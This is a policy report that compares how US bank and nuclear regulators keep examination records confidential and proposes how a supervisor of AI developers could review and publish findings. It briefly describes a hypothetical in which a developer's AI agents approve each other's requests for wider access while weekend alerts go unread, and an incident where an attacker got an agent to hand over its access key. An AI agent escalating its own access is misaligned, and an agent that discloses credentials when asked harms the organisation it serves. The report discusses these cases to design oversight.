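- In *SBAV v. Porter Bancorp*, a federal court in Kentucky found that state law did not protect examination records, so it refused to shield those of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve. The agencies asked it to reconsider, but the parties settled first.
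- In *Fisher v. Ocwen*, a federal court in Texas applied the federal privilege to West Virginia's examination records. State law would have kept them secret, but the court found good cause to disclose them.

Banks' reports of suspicious transactions have stronger protection because a statute makes them confidential. Courts uphold that protection in both kinds of case.

### Showing examiners a lawyer's advice

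Examiners may want to read the legal advice a bank received, for instance on whether a new product was lawful. *Attorney-client privilege* lets the bank keep that advice from its opponents in court, but a client that shows its legal advice to an outsider usually loses the privilege. K&L Gates notes that most courts reject *selective waiver*, the idea that a company can show a privileged document to the government and still withhold it from everyone else.

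Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a bank that gives an examiner a privileged email from its lawyer can still withhold it from a customer who later sues. The section only preserves a privilege that already exists, so it would not protect an ordinary business email that the bank had copied to its lawyer.

Section 1828(x) also does not settle whether examiners can insist on seeing privileged legal advice. NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that they cannot. Under the OCC's rules for formal enforcement cases, the agency has no right to privileged documents, according to Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators*. But JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* reports that bank regulators can interview a bank's in-house lawyers in full, while privilege usually limits such interviews in SEC and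 Justice Department investigations. A bank that wants to stay on good terms with its examiners may find it hard to refuse them, which makes the protection in 1828(x) more valuable.

The protection covers only the types of agency that the section lists. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened in 2011, the list did not include it. The bureau argued that Congress had meant to give it the same status as the older bank regulators, according to Mondaq's *Dodd-Frank Update*. Congress added the bureau to the list in December 2012.

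Without such a law, an organisation that gives privileged documents to one government agency can lose the right to withhold them from another. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave privileged documents to Defense Department auditors, and the tax authorities then asked for them. MIT argued that it had not handed them over voluntarily, but a federal appeals court rejected this argument in 1997 because MIT had chosen to become a defence contractor. A court could reason the same way about an AI developer that had applied for a licence.

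### The Goldman Sachs leak

In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired a former examiner from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to help advise banks. A friend still at the New York Fed gave the new employee confidential documents, including some about a Goldman client that the employee had once supervised. The employee shared the documents with colleagues. Goldman reported the leak to regulators and dismissed the employee and a more senior banker.

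The former examiner and the friend both pleaded guilty to a minor charge of stealing government property under 18 U.S.C. 641. That law carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, or one year if the property is worth $1,000 or less, according to an OCC table of penalties. Both received probation, fines and community service. Goldman paid far more, with $50 million going to New York's Department of Financial Services in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016. The Federal Reserve found that Goldman staff had used CSI in presentations to win business and ordered the bank to improve its controls.

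Prosecutors might find such a case harder today. In 2022 the federal appeals court that covers New York overturned convictions over leaked plans for Medicare payments, because it did not regard confidential regulatory information of that kind as property. The OCC cites this case in its 2026 proposal to remove the warning about 18 U.S.C. 641 from its rule. It would expect to refer a leak for prosecution only in extraordinary circumstances, so an official tempted to help a friend would have less reason to fear prison. The OCC would keep its civil powers, and a firm like Goldman would still face large penalties.

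A narrower criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 1906, would remain. Under it, an examiner who reveals a bank's borrowers or their collateral without permission can go to prison for up to a year (PocketLaw, *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report*).

### What secrecy buys and what it costs

The OCC argues that secrecy prevents runs and encourages cooperation, the same two reasons courts give for exemption 8. Banks will speak more openly if they trust examiners to keep what they hear private, and examiners can criticise a bank more frankly if their criticism will not frighten its customers. The argument about runs is stronger because the harm is easy to see. The effect on candour is plausible but hard to measure, since nobody can observe the same examination with and without secrecy.

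The main drawback of confidentiality is that outsiders cannot judge the supervisor. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made at work. In some of them, colleagues seemed reluctant to confront Goldman Sachs. The New York Fed rejected the criticism. Without the recordings, the public would have had almost no evidence, but a few hours chosen from one examiner's recordings were still a poor basis for judging the whole agency.

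Secrecy also makes it hard for a bank to contest a finding. It cannot publish the examiners' letter and invite experts to respond, or compare its treatment with a competitor's. It can appeal privately, and the OCC publishes summaries of appeals without naming the banks. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Requests Comment on Proposed Rulemaking on the Bank Appeals Process* reports that in February 2026 the agency proposed stronger rules against retaliation and an appeals board that would consider each dispute afresh. These changes could make appeals fairer to banks, but the public still could not tell whether examiners were often wrong.

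### Proposals to loosen the rules

In 2026, the FDIC and the OCC proposed letting banks share more confidential supervisory information without prior approval. The FDIC approved its proposal on 25 June, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). The OCC followed on 3 August and took comments until 5 October. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) calls the plans a significant departure.

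The OCC would allow sharing with six kinds of recipient, when this was necessary or appropriate for effective supervision:

| Recipient | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Affiliated companies | None specific to them |
| Service providers | US companies with a contract and a business need; the bank keeps a log |
| Candidates for senior executive posts | One at a time for each post, with the board's approval |
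| Possible merger partners | No more than three, in good-faith negotiations; they give up any claim against the OCC over the information |
| A merger partner's lawyers and consultants | Based in the United States |
| Non-profit organisations | To publish anonymised, combined data or, for trade associations, to argue for their members |

Most recipients of confidential supervisory information would have to sign a confidentiality agreement that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency could enforce in court. A merger partner would also have to promise not to mention the information in any agreement with the bank. Otherwise the two companies could make their deal depend on a better rating, which would put pressure on the examiners.

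The option in the last row would do the most for accountability. A trade association could collect findings from many banks and show that examiners treated similar weaknesses differently, and a university could study the same data without a stake in the result. But banks would decide what to share and might favour the cases that made examiners look unreasonable. The OCC also asked whether banks should be able to share CSI directly with one another, but worried that they might then pressure each other to disclose it.

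None of this would let a bank publish its rating. The public would gain mainly from a proposal to release records on request once they were 25 years old, unless an exemption applied and the OCC had good cause to withhold them. The OCC reasons that disclosure after that long would be very unlikely to make anyone less candid. Historians would benefit, but a record from 2022 would normally stay secret until 2047, far too late to help correct a supervisor's mistakes.

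While the agencies were proposing to let banks share more, they were also tightening their own handling of sensitive data. In April 2025 the OCC disclosed that intruders had accessed staff emails containing sensitive information about banks. In July 2026 the bank regulators said they would limit how they send and store the most sensitive material and use alternatives such as reading it at the bank (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). The FDIC and the other agencies also promised to tell a bank about any material breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevented them.

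### What the NRC publishes

The NRC treats its records as public by default. It posts inspection reports in an online library, usually with the operator's name, a description of each finding and its colour rating. If a finding might be rated white or worse, the operator can dispute it at a meeting that the public can normally attend. An operator can also argue its case in the press, which a bank cannot do.

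The exceptions are in 10 CFR 2.390. A company that wants the NRC to withhold a trade secret must mark the relevant passages and submit a sworn statement explaining, among other things, whether it normally keeps the information secret and how release would help competitors. Even if the NRC agrees the information is confidential, it can weigh the company's interest against the public's need to understand a decision. The company therefore has to justify keeping each secret confidential, whereas a bank's examination records are confidential by default.

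The same regulation lets the NRC withhold details of how a plant protects itself against attack. The NRC publicly describes a serious security finding only as "greater than green", without giving the exact colour or describing the weakness.

The nuclear industry does inspect and grade its own plants in private, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which it founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute voluntarily gave some of its reports to the NRC on condition that the agency keep them secret. When a campaign group requested them, a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) that the agency could withhold commercial information that a company had volunteered and would not normally make public. Operators evidently value frank criticism in private, but the NRC can do its own work mostly in public.

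### Which reasons apply to AI developers

Bank regulators keep more of what they learn confidential than nuclear regulators do, mainly because publicity can make a bank fail and poses no similar danger to a reactor. Public hearings have also long been part of nuclear licensing, and people who live near a plant have a direct interest in its condition. Depositors have less need to know about their bank's condition because the government insures most of their money.

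| Consideration | Bank | Reactor | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could bad news cause the failure? | Yes, through a run | No | Probably not |
| Do examiners depend on candid staff? | Heavily | Partly; they can inspect the equipment | Heavily |
| Would competitors gain from the evidence? | Somewhat | Somewhat | A great deal |
| Would attackers gain from the evidence? | Somewhat | Yes | Yes |
| Could a failure physically harm outsiders? | No | Yes | Yes |

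On this comparison, most of the examiners' conclusions about an AI developer could be public, as they are for a reactor. Competitors and attackers would learn much less from those conclusions than from the evidence behind them, such as the developer's training methods, model weights and the layout of its defences. If staff had ignored alerts at weekends, for example, the regulator could say so once the developer had fixed the problem, without revealing how the monitoring software worked.

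Candour is the hardest reason for confidentiality to assess. AI examiners would rely on conversations more than nuclear inspectors do, so they could learn much less if who said what were published. Publishing a conclusion would do less damage if nobody could trace it to an individual, although managers might still become more guarded.

Existing law would not produce this balance, because exemption 8 covers only supervisors of financial institutions. An AI supervisor would have to rely partly on exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtains from a company. Exemption 4 would cover much of the evidence but not the examiners' judgement of it. A journalist might therefore obtain a findings letter with the technical details removed, perhaps before the developer had fixed the weakness it described.

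Legal advice that a developer shares with an AI regulator would have less protection than advice a bank shares with its supervisor, because section 1828(x) does not list any AI regulator. New York may be an exception, because the section covers information that "any person" submits to a state bank supervisor in the course of its regulatory work, and the state's new AI office is part of the department that supervises its banks. A developer could argue that this wording already protects its legal advice, but a court might decide that Congress had only banking in mind.

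## How could examiners see an AI developer's secrets without exposing them?

Existing US law would not fully protect what an AI developer shows its examiners. A new statute could close the gaps, but it could not recover a stolen model. Examiners should therefore leave most secrets at the company and take away only the conclusions they need.

### Six kinds of secret

The table suggests how a supervisor could treat each kind of secret, beginning with those whose exposure would most endanger the public.

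| Secret | What a leak could do | Must examiners see it? | May they take it away? | What may they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Let a thief run the model and remove its safeguards | They must be able to test the model, but need no copy | Never | Whether the developer protects the weights well |
| Security weaknesses | Show an attacker, or an AI agent, the way in | Yes, in full | A short description, kept on an isolated system | The weakness in general terms, after the repair |
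| Dangerous-capability results | Give away working instructions for a weapon or cyberattack | Yes | Scores, but not transcripts | Whether the model crossed a danger threshold |
| Training methods | Help a competitor or a foreign state catch up | Only the parts that bear on a safety question | Notes on a fault, but not the method | That training had a fault, and whether the developer corrected it |
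| Customer data | Expose people who never agreed to an examination | Rarely, and with names removed | No | Totals only |
| Business plans | Help competitors, or investors who trade on them | Only plans that affect risk, such as when a new model enters internal use | Dates and staff numbers needed to plan examinations | Nothing the developer has not announced |

Protecting the weights comes first because nobody can undo their theft. A security weakness may be just as dangerous until the developer repairs it, but after that most of the reason for secrecy disappears.

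METR (2026) uses a different order, sorting company data into four levels with training processes, release dates and internal incidents at the top, above the keys that give access to unreleased models or to models without their usual safeguards. A private evaluator depends on companies' trust, so it has to take commercial harm very seriously. A supervisor should put harm to the public first, which would place those keys far above a release date.

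Harmless facts can also reveal a secret when someone combines them. In its confidentiality rules, METR (2026) warns staff that even confirming they lack access to something reveals information. If a supervisor told a journalist that two developers had no new model to test and refused to comment on a third, the journalist could guess that the third had one.

### Reading the evidence without removing it

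Inspectors in other fields already work with material they cannot take away. Charnock and colleagues cite three useful precedents:

- A bank under inspection by the European Central Bank (ECB) must give the team workstations in a lockable room. Inspectors get read-only access to the bank's systems, and outside members of the team sign individual confidentiality agreements.
- Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, may visit only agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities. The state can send its own representatives with them and must consent to each inspector's appointment, partly to protect industrial secrets.
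- In patent lawsuits in the federal court for northern California, experts read the other side's source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices. They cannot copy the code, and the lawyers log every inspection. The court's model order does let them ask for printouts of short passages that they need for court filings.

An examination of an AI developer could combine these methods. The supervisor would first vet each examiner for security risks and financial ties. The developer would provide a locked room, away from teams outside the scope of the examination. Examiners would leave their phones at the door and use company laptops with read-only access to the relevant systems. Software would log every file they opened. Before they left, a reviewer would screen their notes for anything that had to stay behind. If a finding depended on a few lines of code, the examiners could request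 a printout of those lines, as the patent experts do.

Some tasks would need more than read-only access. Alder's examiners had to rerun the company's tests with better tools and a version of the model without safety training. They could do that in a separate test environment on Alder's premises. Testing a live monitor is harder because it may set off real alarms. Charnock and colleagues suggest labelling the evaluators' activity so that staff can filter out the alerts, but then the test would not show how staff respond to an alert. One remedy would be to tell only one or two senior security managers which alerts belong to the test.

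Each of these protections could also give the company some control over the examination. Managers can infer what the examiners suspect from a log of opened files. Whoever screens the notes could remove criticism along with secrets, and a developer that can reject individual examiners may reject the most demanding ones. In Transluce's pilot at OpenAI, for instance, OpenAI approves each evaluator in advance and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can challenge a refusal through OpenAI's dispute procedure and publish how refusals affected its conclusions, but it cannot make OpenAI grant access.

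A supervisor could keep the protections but take control of them. It would hold the access log and alert the developer only to signs of misuse. Its own security officer would screen the examiners' notes, with a company representative pointing out trade secrets. A sealed copy of the original notes would stay in a safe on site in case of a dispute. The developer could object to an examiner over a conflict of interest, but the supervisor would decide. The IAEA gives states a stronger veto over inspectors because it inspects them by treaty, a claim that a licensed company doesn't have.

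Examiners would still remember what they saw, so they would also need a cooling-off period before taking certain jobs. The one-year rule for senior US bank examiners covers only banks they examined. An AI rule should cover every frontier developer, since an examiner's knowledge of one company would be most valuable to its competitors. The restriction would make recruitment harder, and the supervisor might have to pay former examiners while they wait. But Charnock and colleagues point out that examiners under strong restrictions could pose less risk of taking secrets to a competitor than the developer's own employees, who may be able to join one immediately.

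### The supervisor as a target

An organisation that examines several developers is an attractive target, because one successful attack could expose secrets from all of them. METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026. It believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either, although they could have accessed some in the second.

In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server, using an application the researcher had built with AI help. A fault in the application silently disabled its login check. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its access key, and used the key over three weeks to spend about $600,000 in computing credits on public models. METR did not notice at first, partly because heavy use was normal and the model's developer had donated the credits, so no bill arrived.

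In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive model data. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

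METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of keys. It deserves credit for publishing the details. The May incident is more worrying for a supervisor, because METR already had a sensible classification system and it still failed because of one misplaced dataset. Government agencies are vulnerable too, as the OCC's 2025 email breach showed.

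The surest way for a supervisor to protect a developer's secrets is to hold fewer of them, for instance by never copying weights or training code. It could adopt some of METR's practices to protect what it must hold. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions about confidential work. METR also warns them about betting on prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge, and about meeting titles that appear on screens outside conference rooms.

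Strict separation would make horizontal reviews harder, since they require someone to compare developers. The supervisor could let a small comparison team see scores and findings from every company while the underlying evidence stayed with the examiners assigned to each company. The supervisor should also have to tell a developer promptly about any breach involving the developer's information, as the US bank regulators have promised to do for banks.

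### When publication becomes a taking

Some disclosures would be lawful only if the government paid for them. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides for sale. It objected when the law let the EPA publish some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products. The Supreme Court held that a company loses its property in a secret once others may see or use it. Whether that loss was a taking depended mainly on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data. The law had changed twice, so the answer depended on when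 Monsanto submitted them.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then promised | Would later disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data that Monsanto had marked, and the EPA accepted, as trade secrets | Yes, unless Monsanto received adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Limited protection; the EPA could publish much of the safety data | No |

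Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the first period. She thought publishing the oldest data would also be a taking, but that the agency's own use of the data was a separate question that needed more evidence.

Congress could therefore avoid most claims by AI developers by stating in advance what the supervisor might publish. It should not promise secrecy and then allow publication. The Court looked at when Monsanto submitted its data, not when it produced them, so clear terms could probably cover a training method that a developer invented before the statute but showed to examiners afterwards. The statute should also say whether the supervisor may use one developer's test methods to examine another, because Monsanto complained partly about the use of its data for a competitor's application.

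A second condition is less certain to be met. The Court treated Monsanto's submission as voluntary because the company got the economic advantages of registration in exchange. An AI developer might reply that building models is an ordinary business and that permission to continue is no benefit. Similar arguments have sometimes worked. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have led the state to publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court described Monsanto's benefit as a licence to sell dangerous chemicals and refused to treat the sale of raisins the same way. An AI licence would be easier to defend if Congress set out the dangers of frontier models in the statute. Congress would also need to do this to justify inspections without a warrant.

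Even where a taking occurs, the usual remedy is payment. That might satisfy a pesticide company, but money could not repair the harm from publishing an unfixed weakness in a developer's defences, so the statute would still have to forbid some disclosures outright.

### What existing AI laws promise

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to maintain confidentiality. They must protect trade secrets, including source code, as well as public security and the integrity of investigations. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. Authorities can still issue warnings, and obligations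 under criminal law still apply.

California's SB 53 protects documents mainly from public requests, by exempting reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use, and employees' reports from the state's public records law. Officials may pass incident and employee reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after strongly considering trade secrets and security. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming developers. The exemption in New York's amended RAISE Act appears similar. Illinois's general records law exempts trade secrets that a company submits under a claim of confidentiality if disclosure would cause competitive harm.

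Article 78 is the better model for a supervisor because it governs how officials handle information. An exemption from a records law lets an agency refuse a request for a document, but does not by itself stop officials from using that document for something else. Article 78 still lacks a duty to publish findings, and its limits on the purposes for which officials may use information are brief for an agency that would see a company's most sensitive systems every day.

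### Secrets can be misused inside government

The US government already has a small centre in the Commerce Department that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to two presidential advisers, one on science and one on cybersecurity. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cited two anonymous former officials who said CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

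According to ABC News, the centre has an annual budget of $10 million, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Neither story alleges that anyone misused a company's secrets. But the White House also influences trade policy, government contracts and export controls, and a confidential test result could be useful in all of them. A developer in a dispute with the administration might reasonably fear that officials would use a weakness it had shown to testers as a pretext for an order against it. The law would have to limit what officials may use the information for, because an ordinary secrecy rule does not help when the information never leaves the government. Informal reporting makes such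 a limit hard to enforce, since it may leave no record of who learned what.

### Clauses for an AI confidentiality statute

The draft below borrows from bank supervision, which has a long-established law of confidential supervisory information, but leaves more room for publication.

> 1. **Ownership.** The developer owns what it submits. The supervisor owns its findings, which the developer may show to its directors, lawyers, auditors and insurers.
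> 2. **Use.** Officials may use the information only to supervise AI developers and enforce this Act. Any official outside the supervisor, including one in the White House, must request it in writing and state the purpose. The supervisor logs each request and reports it to Congress.
> 3. **Police and intelligence agencies.** Police need a court order, except to prevent an imminent threat to life. Intelligence agencies may receive what they need to counter a specific threat to a developer, but may not exploit a weakness that examiners found.
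> 4. **Foreign supervisors.** Foreign supervisors may receive findings under a written agreement that protects them equally well. They may not receive weights, training methods or details of unfixed weaknesses.
> 5. **Legal privilege.** A developer that shows the supervisor a lawyer's advice can still withhold it from everyone else.
> 6. **Protected disclosures.** No confidentiality agreement prevents employees, contractors or examiners from reporting a serious danger or a breach of law to the supervisor, its inspector general or a designated committee of Congress. Nobody may punish them for doing so.
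> 7. **Publication.** The supervisor publishes each serious finding within 90 days, or states that it is withholding one and why.

The second clause may face a constitutional challenge, because a president could argue that Congress cannot keep an executive agency's information from the White House. The written request, the log and the report to Congress would then matter more than the ban, since they would at least record who had asked for what.

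The third has a drawback, because an intelligence agency might find an unfixed weakness in a model very useful against a foreign government that relied on the model. But developers would have a strong reason to hide weaknesses if they expected examiners to pass them on for that purpose. The limit on police access likewise encourages candour but slows some investigations. Examiners who came across evidence of a serious crime could still ask prosecutors to seek a court order.

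Private assessors need the same protection when they work for the supervisor. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that feared the same outcome might tell an assessor very little, so the statute should cover contractors' reports and working papers as well as the supervisor's own. Courts could still obtain the developer's original records under the ordinary rules, because a company should not be able to keep evidence out of court by showing it to an examiner.

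The sixth clause covers examiners because an examiner who believes that colleagues are protecting a developer needs a lawful way to report it. Those who receive reports would need secure systems too. The clause would not protect someone who posted an unfixed weakness online.

### How much to publish

A supervisor could choose among three ways of reporting to the public.

| Model | What the public learns | Main drawback | Best use |
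|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that the examination took place | Outsiders cannot judge the developer or the supervisor | Temporarily, while a dangerous weakness remains open |
| Findings without evidence | What was wrong, how serious it was and whether the developer corrected it | Readers must trust the supervisor's judgement | Ordinary examinations |
| Full report with narrow redactions | The findings, evidence, methods and limits | It takes longer, and a detail that seemed harmless may help an attacker | Serious incidents and an annual report on each developer |

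Charnock and colleagues also discuss stating only that a review took place, but warn that readers could mistake this for a finding that nothing was wrong. Their preference for detailed quarterly reports makes sense for private evaluators, whose main influence comes from publicity. A supervisor that can order corrections has less need to publish all its evidence each time.

Developers also want time to fix problems before findings are published. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include this time. The delay is reasonable if it has a deadline. Otherwise, a developer could keep a finding secret by leaving the problem unfixed.

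Some restrictions go too far. Transluce will test at least one OpenAI model that is available only inside the company, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models. So the public will learn nothing from the pilot about these models, which may never undergo a public release review. A supervisor could keep a model's name and launch date secret and still report whether the model had misbehaved.

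### Who decides a disputed redaction?

Suppose Elm's examiners want to publish this passage:

> Elm's agents could approve each other's requests for wider access through a service called Gatehouse. Nobody read alerts at weekends. Elm's safety staff reported the problem in March, but the board did not discuss it until June.

Elm asks the supervisor to remove all three sentences. The name of the service could help an attacker and adds little for the reader, so it should go. The sentence about weekends is dangerous until Elm has weekend staff, after which the supervisor can publish it. The last sentence is embarrassing but reveals nothing an attacker or competitor could use, so it should stay.

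Developers now usually make this decision themselves or have the first say. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. This is better than letting the managers under criticism decide, but the committee is still part of the organisation that the report may embarrass.

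An outside reader can also check a developer's redactions and say whether the missing text matters, but cannot restore it. Anthropic gave METR (2026) the unredacted version of its sabotage risk report for the model Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review included a synopsis of the redactions. For a later review of a different Anthropic risk report, METR used a version containing five passages withheld from the public.

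Under a statute, one of the supervisor's officials who took no part in the examination should decide what to redact. The developer would have ten working days to identify each passage it wanted removed, name the harm that publication would cause and explain why a shorter cut would not prevent it. The official would publish the rest of the report on time, marking each redaction and giving the reason for it. If the official rejected a redaction, the developer could ask a judge to review the passage in private, and the passage would stay out of the report until the judge ruled. US companies can already sue to stop an agency from releasing their confidential information, so this procedure would mainly add a deadline and prevent disputes from delaying the rest of the report.

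The supervisor might also redact too much, for example to hide that its examiners had known about Elm's weekends since January. Its inspector general should therefore receive every report in full and have the power to publish any passage that the supervisor withheld only to protect itself.

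## Does examination prevent failures?

Research on banks shows that supervision makes them take less risk, and one study estimates that a sudden loss of supervisors led to about 24 extra failures. But supervisors have missed or mishandled serious dangers at institutions they were examining, including Silicon Valley Bank and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. No study has measured whether examination makes an AI developer safer.

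The effect of examination on failures is hard to measure because supervisors spend the most time on the companies that worry them, so a simple comparison could make examination look like a cause of failure. The best studies use cases where banks got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to their condition.

### When the supervisors quit

In the early 1980s, an office in Little Rock, Arkansas, supervised savings and loan associations (S&Ls) in five states. S&Ls took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the office moved to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned, and only two of those who stayed were field supervisors. The office had almost 500 institutions to supervise. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treat the move as a natural experiment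 because it changed only the oversight, not the federal rules.

Congress had recently let S&Ls invest more in commercial property and construction, which were riskier than home loans. The researchers compared federally chartered S&Ls in the district with those elsewhere, before and after the move. Kandrac and Schlusche's 2018 draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, gives these figures, which may differ slightly from the published ones:

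| Outcome | Difference from S&Ls in other districts |
|---|---|
| Risky property investments | Rose by 3.5 to 5 percentage points of assets on average, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985 |
| Total assets | Grew 15% to 21% more |
| Core capital | Fell by about 1 percentage point of assets |
| Odds of failure | About 30% higher (estimated) |
| Cost of each failure | About 30 percentage points of assets higher |

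The S&Ls' reported capital rose because they made more use of accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Anyone who relied on their financial reports would have thought they were getting safer.

In early 1986, other districts sent 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks of intensive work. Many institutions had not been fully examined for two or three years. The gap in risky investments stopped growing when the visitors arrived, although the visitors knew little about the institutions. Supervisors also sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, largely because of what the visitors found.

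Falling oil prices probably don't fully explain the results. Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, but Arkansas produced little, and its S&Ls also took on more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Similar commercial banks in the Little Rock district had different supervisors and showed no such change.

The evidence on failures is less direct. The researchers measured how risky investments affected the chance of failure in other districts, then applied that relationship to the extra risk in this one. By this calculation, which they describe as naive, the extra risk raised the chance of failure from 26% to about 31%. That amounts to roughly 24 more failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the government's insurance fund.

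The S&L system separated examiners, who looked for technical breaches in the accounts, from supervisors, who judged the quality of loans and managers and asked for corrections. The move mostly removed supervisors, so the study provides more evidence about judgement than about checking rules. But examinations per institution also fell by 28%, and many were cut to less than a day, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of losing supervisors from the effect of fewer and shorter examinations.

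It also compares ordinary supervision with almost none, in an industry where many owners had little of their own money left to lose and the government insured the deposits. A supervisor deciding whether to assign eight or 11 examiners to one company would learn little from it.

### More attention at similar banks

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) comes closer to answering that question. Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts gives extra attention to its largest banks, so a bank with $20 billion in assets might get more attention in a district where it ranks third than in one where it ranks fifteenth. According to the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics (2016), the top five banks in a district receive 15% to 50% more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five.

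Hirtle and colleagues found that banks that received more attention from supervisors made safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in industry downturns. These banks did not grow more slowly or earn less. In an early summary of the work, however, the same researchers reported that the banks' shares had lower returns as well as lower risk.

This is good evidence that extra hours help even where supervision is already adequate. But it depends on top-five banks differing from their matches only in how much attention supervisors give them, and a locally prominent bank might be more cautious anyway. The main results are also about risk and earnings, not failures.

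### The same bank under different examiners

More hours achieve little if examiners are unwilling to criticise. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied US banks that federal and state examiners take turns examining on a fixed schedule. The bank and the rating system stay the same when the agency changes. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners.

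The study found more failures in states whose examiners were more lenient. This is weaker evidence than the comparison within each bank, because states also differ in their economies. Kandrac and Schlusche note that Agarwal and colleagues found no link between the number of examiners and leniency. So some of the difference between agencies seems to come from standards and incentives, which a larger staff would not change.

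Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, ask whether examiners learn anything that the figures do not already show. They took 25,245 examinations of 2,593 US bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023 and predicted each rating from the bank's finances, its share price if it had one, and its previous rating. The predictions explained 70% to 80% of the variation in ratings.

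The 70% to 80% figure suggests that ratings change slowly and mostly follow the bank's finances. It doesn't mean outsiders could have predicted that much of a rating, because the previous rating was confidential and reflected earlier examiners' private knowledge.

Ratings differed from the predictions by an average of 0.22 of a grade. The differences were larger when examiners worked on site, had an office near the bank or were rating a privately held bank, about which the public knows less. These effects were small. On-site work added 0.027 of a grade, and almost nothing when the comparison was limited to banks that had changed examiners, though the effect of having an office nearby remained. This gives some support to keeping examiners close to a company, but little to requiring that they be permanently based inside it.

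The departures did predict what banks did next:

| Rating compared with the prediction | Change at the bank in the following year |
|---|---|
| One grade tougher | 5.9% fewer assets; equity up by 0.3 percentage points of assets; no clear change in bad loans |
| One grade more lenient | Bad loans up by 0.1 percentage points of assets, against an average of 1.3% |

A poor rating itself limits what a bank may do, so a bank shrinking after a tough rating does not prove that the examiner was right. Bad loans did not change, which could mean that the examiner raised a false alarm or that the bank corrected the problem in time. The result for lenient ratings is also ambiguous, because leniency may have let the bank take more risk, or the prediction may have been more accurate than the examiner. The study did not test whether departures predicted failure.

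It did find that an examiner's toughness partly carries over from one bank to the next. An examiner who had rated other banks a full grade more harshly than predicted rated the next one about a quarter of a grade more harshly. Ratings were also unusually lenient when banks were most vulnerable, during the 2007–2009 financial crisis and again before the bank failures of 2023, and were toughest in 2014.

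Tarullo, a Harvard professor, concludes that research as a whole suggests supervision has made banks safer. But the research leaves open whether supervision is effective enough to counter a large weakness at a bank that complies with the rules, as in the case of Silicon Valley Bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank quadrupled in size within a few years by taking deposits from start-ups and technology companies. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with roughly 45% across the industry, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of the deposits into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

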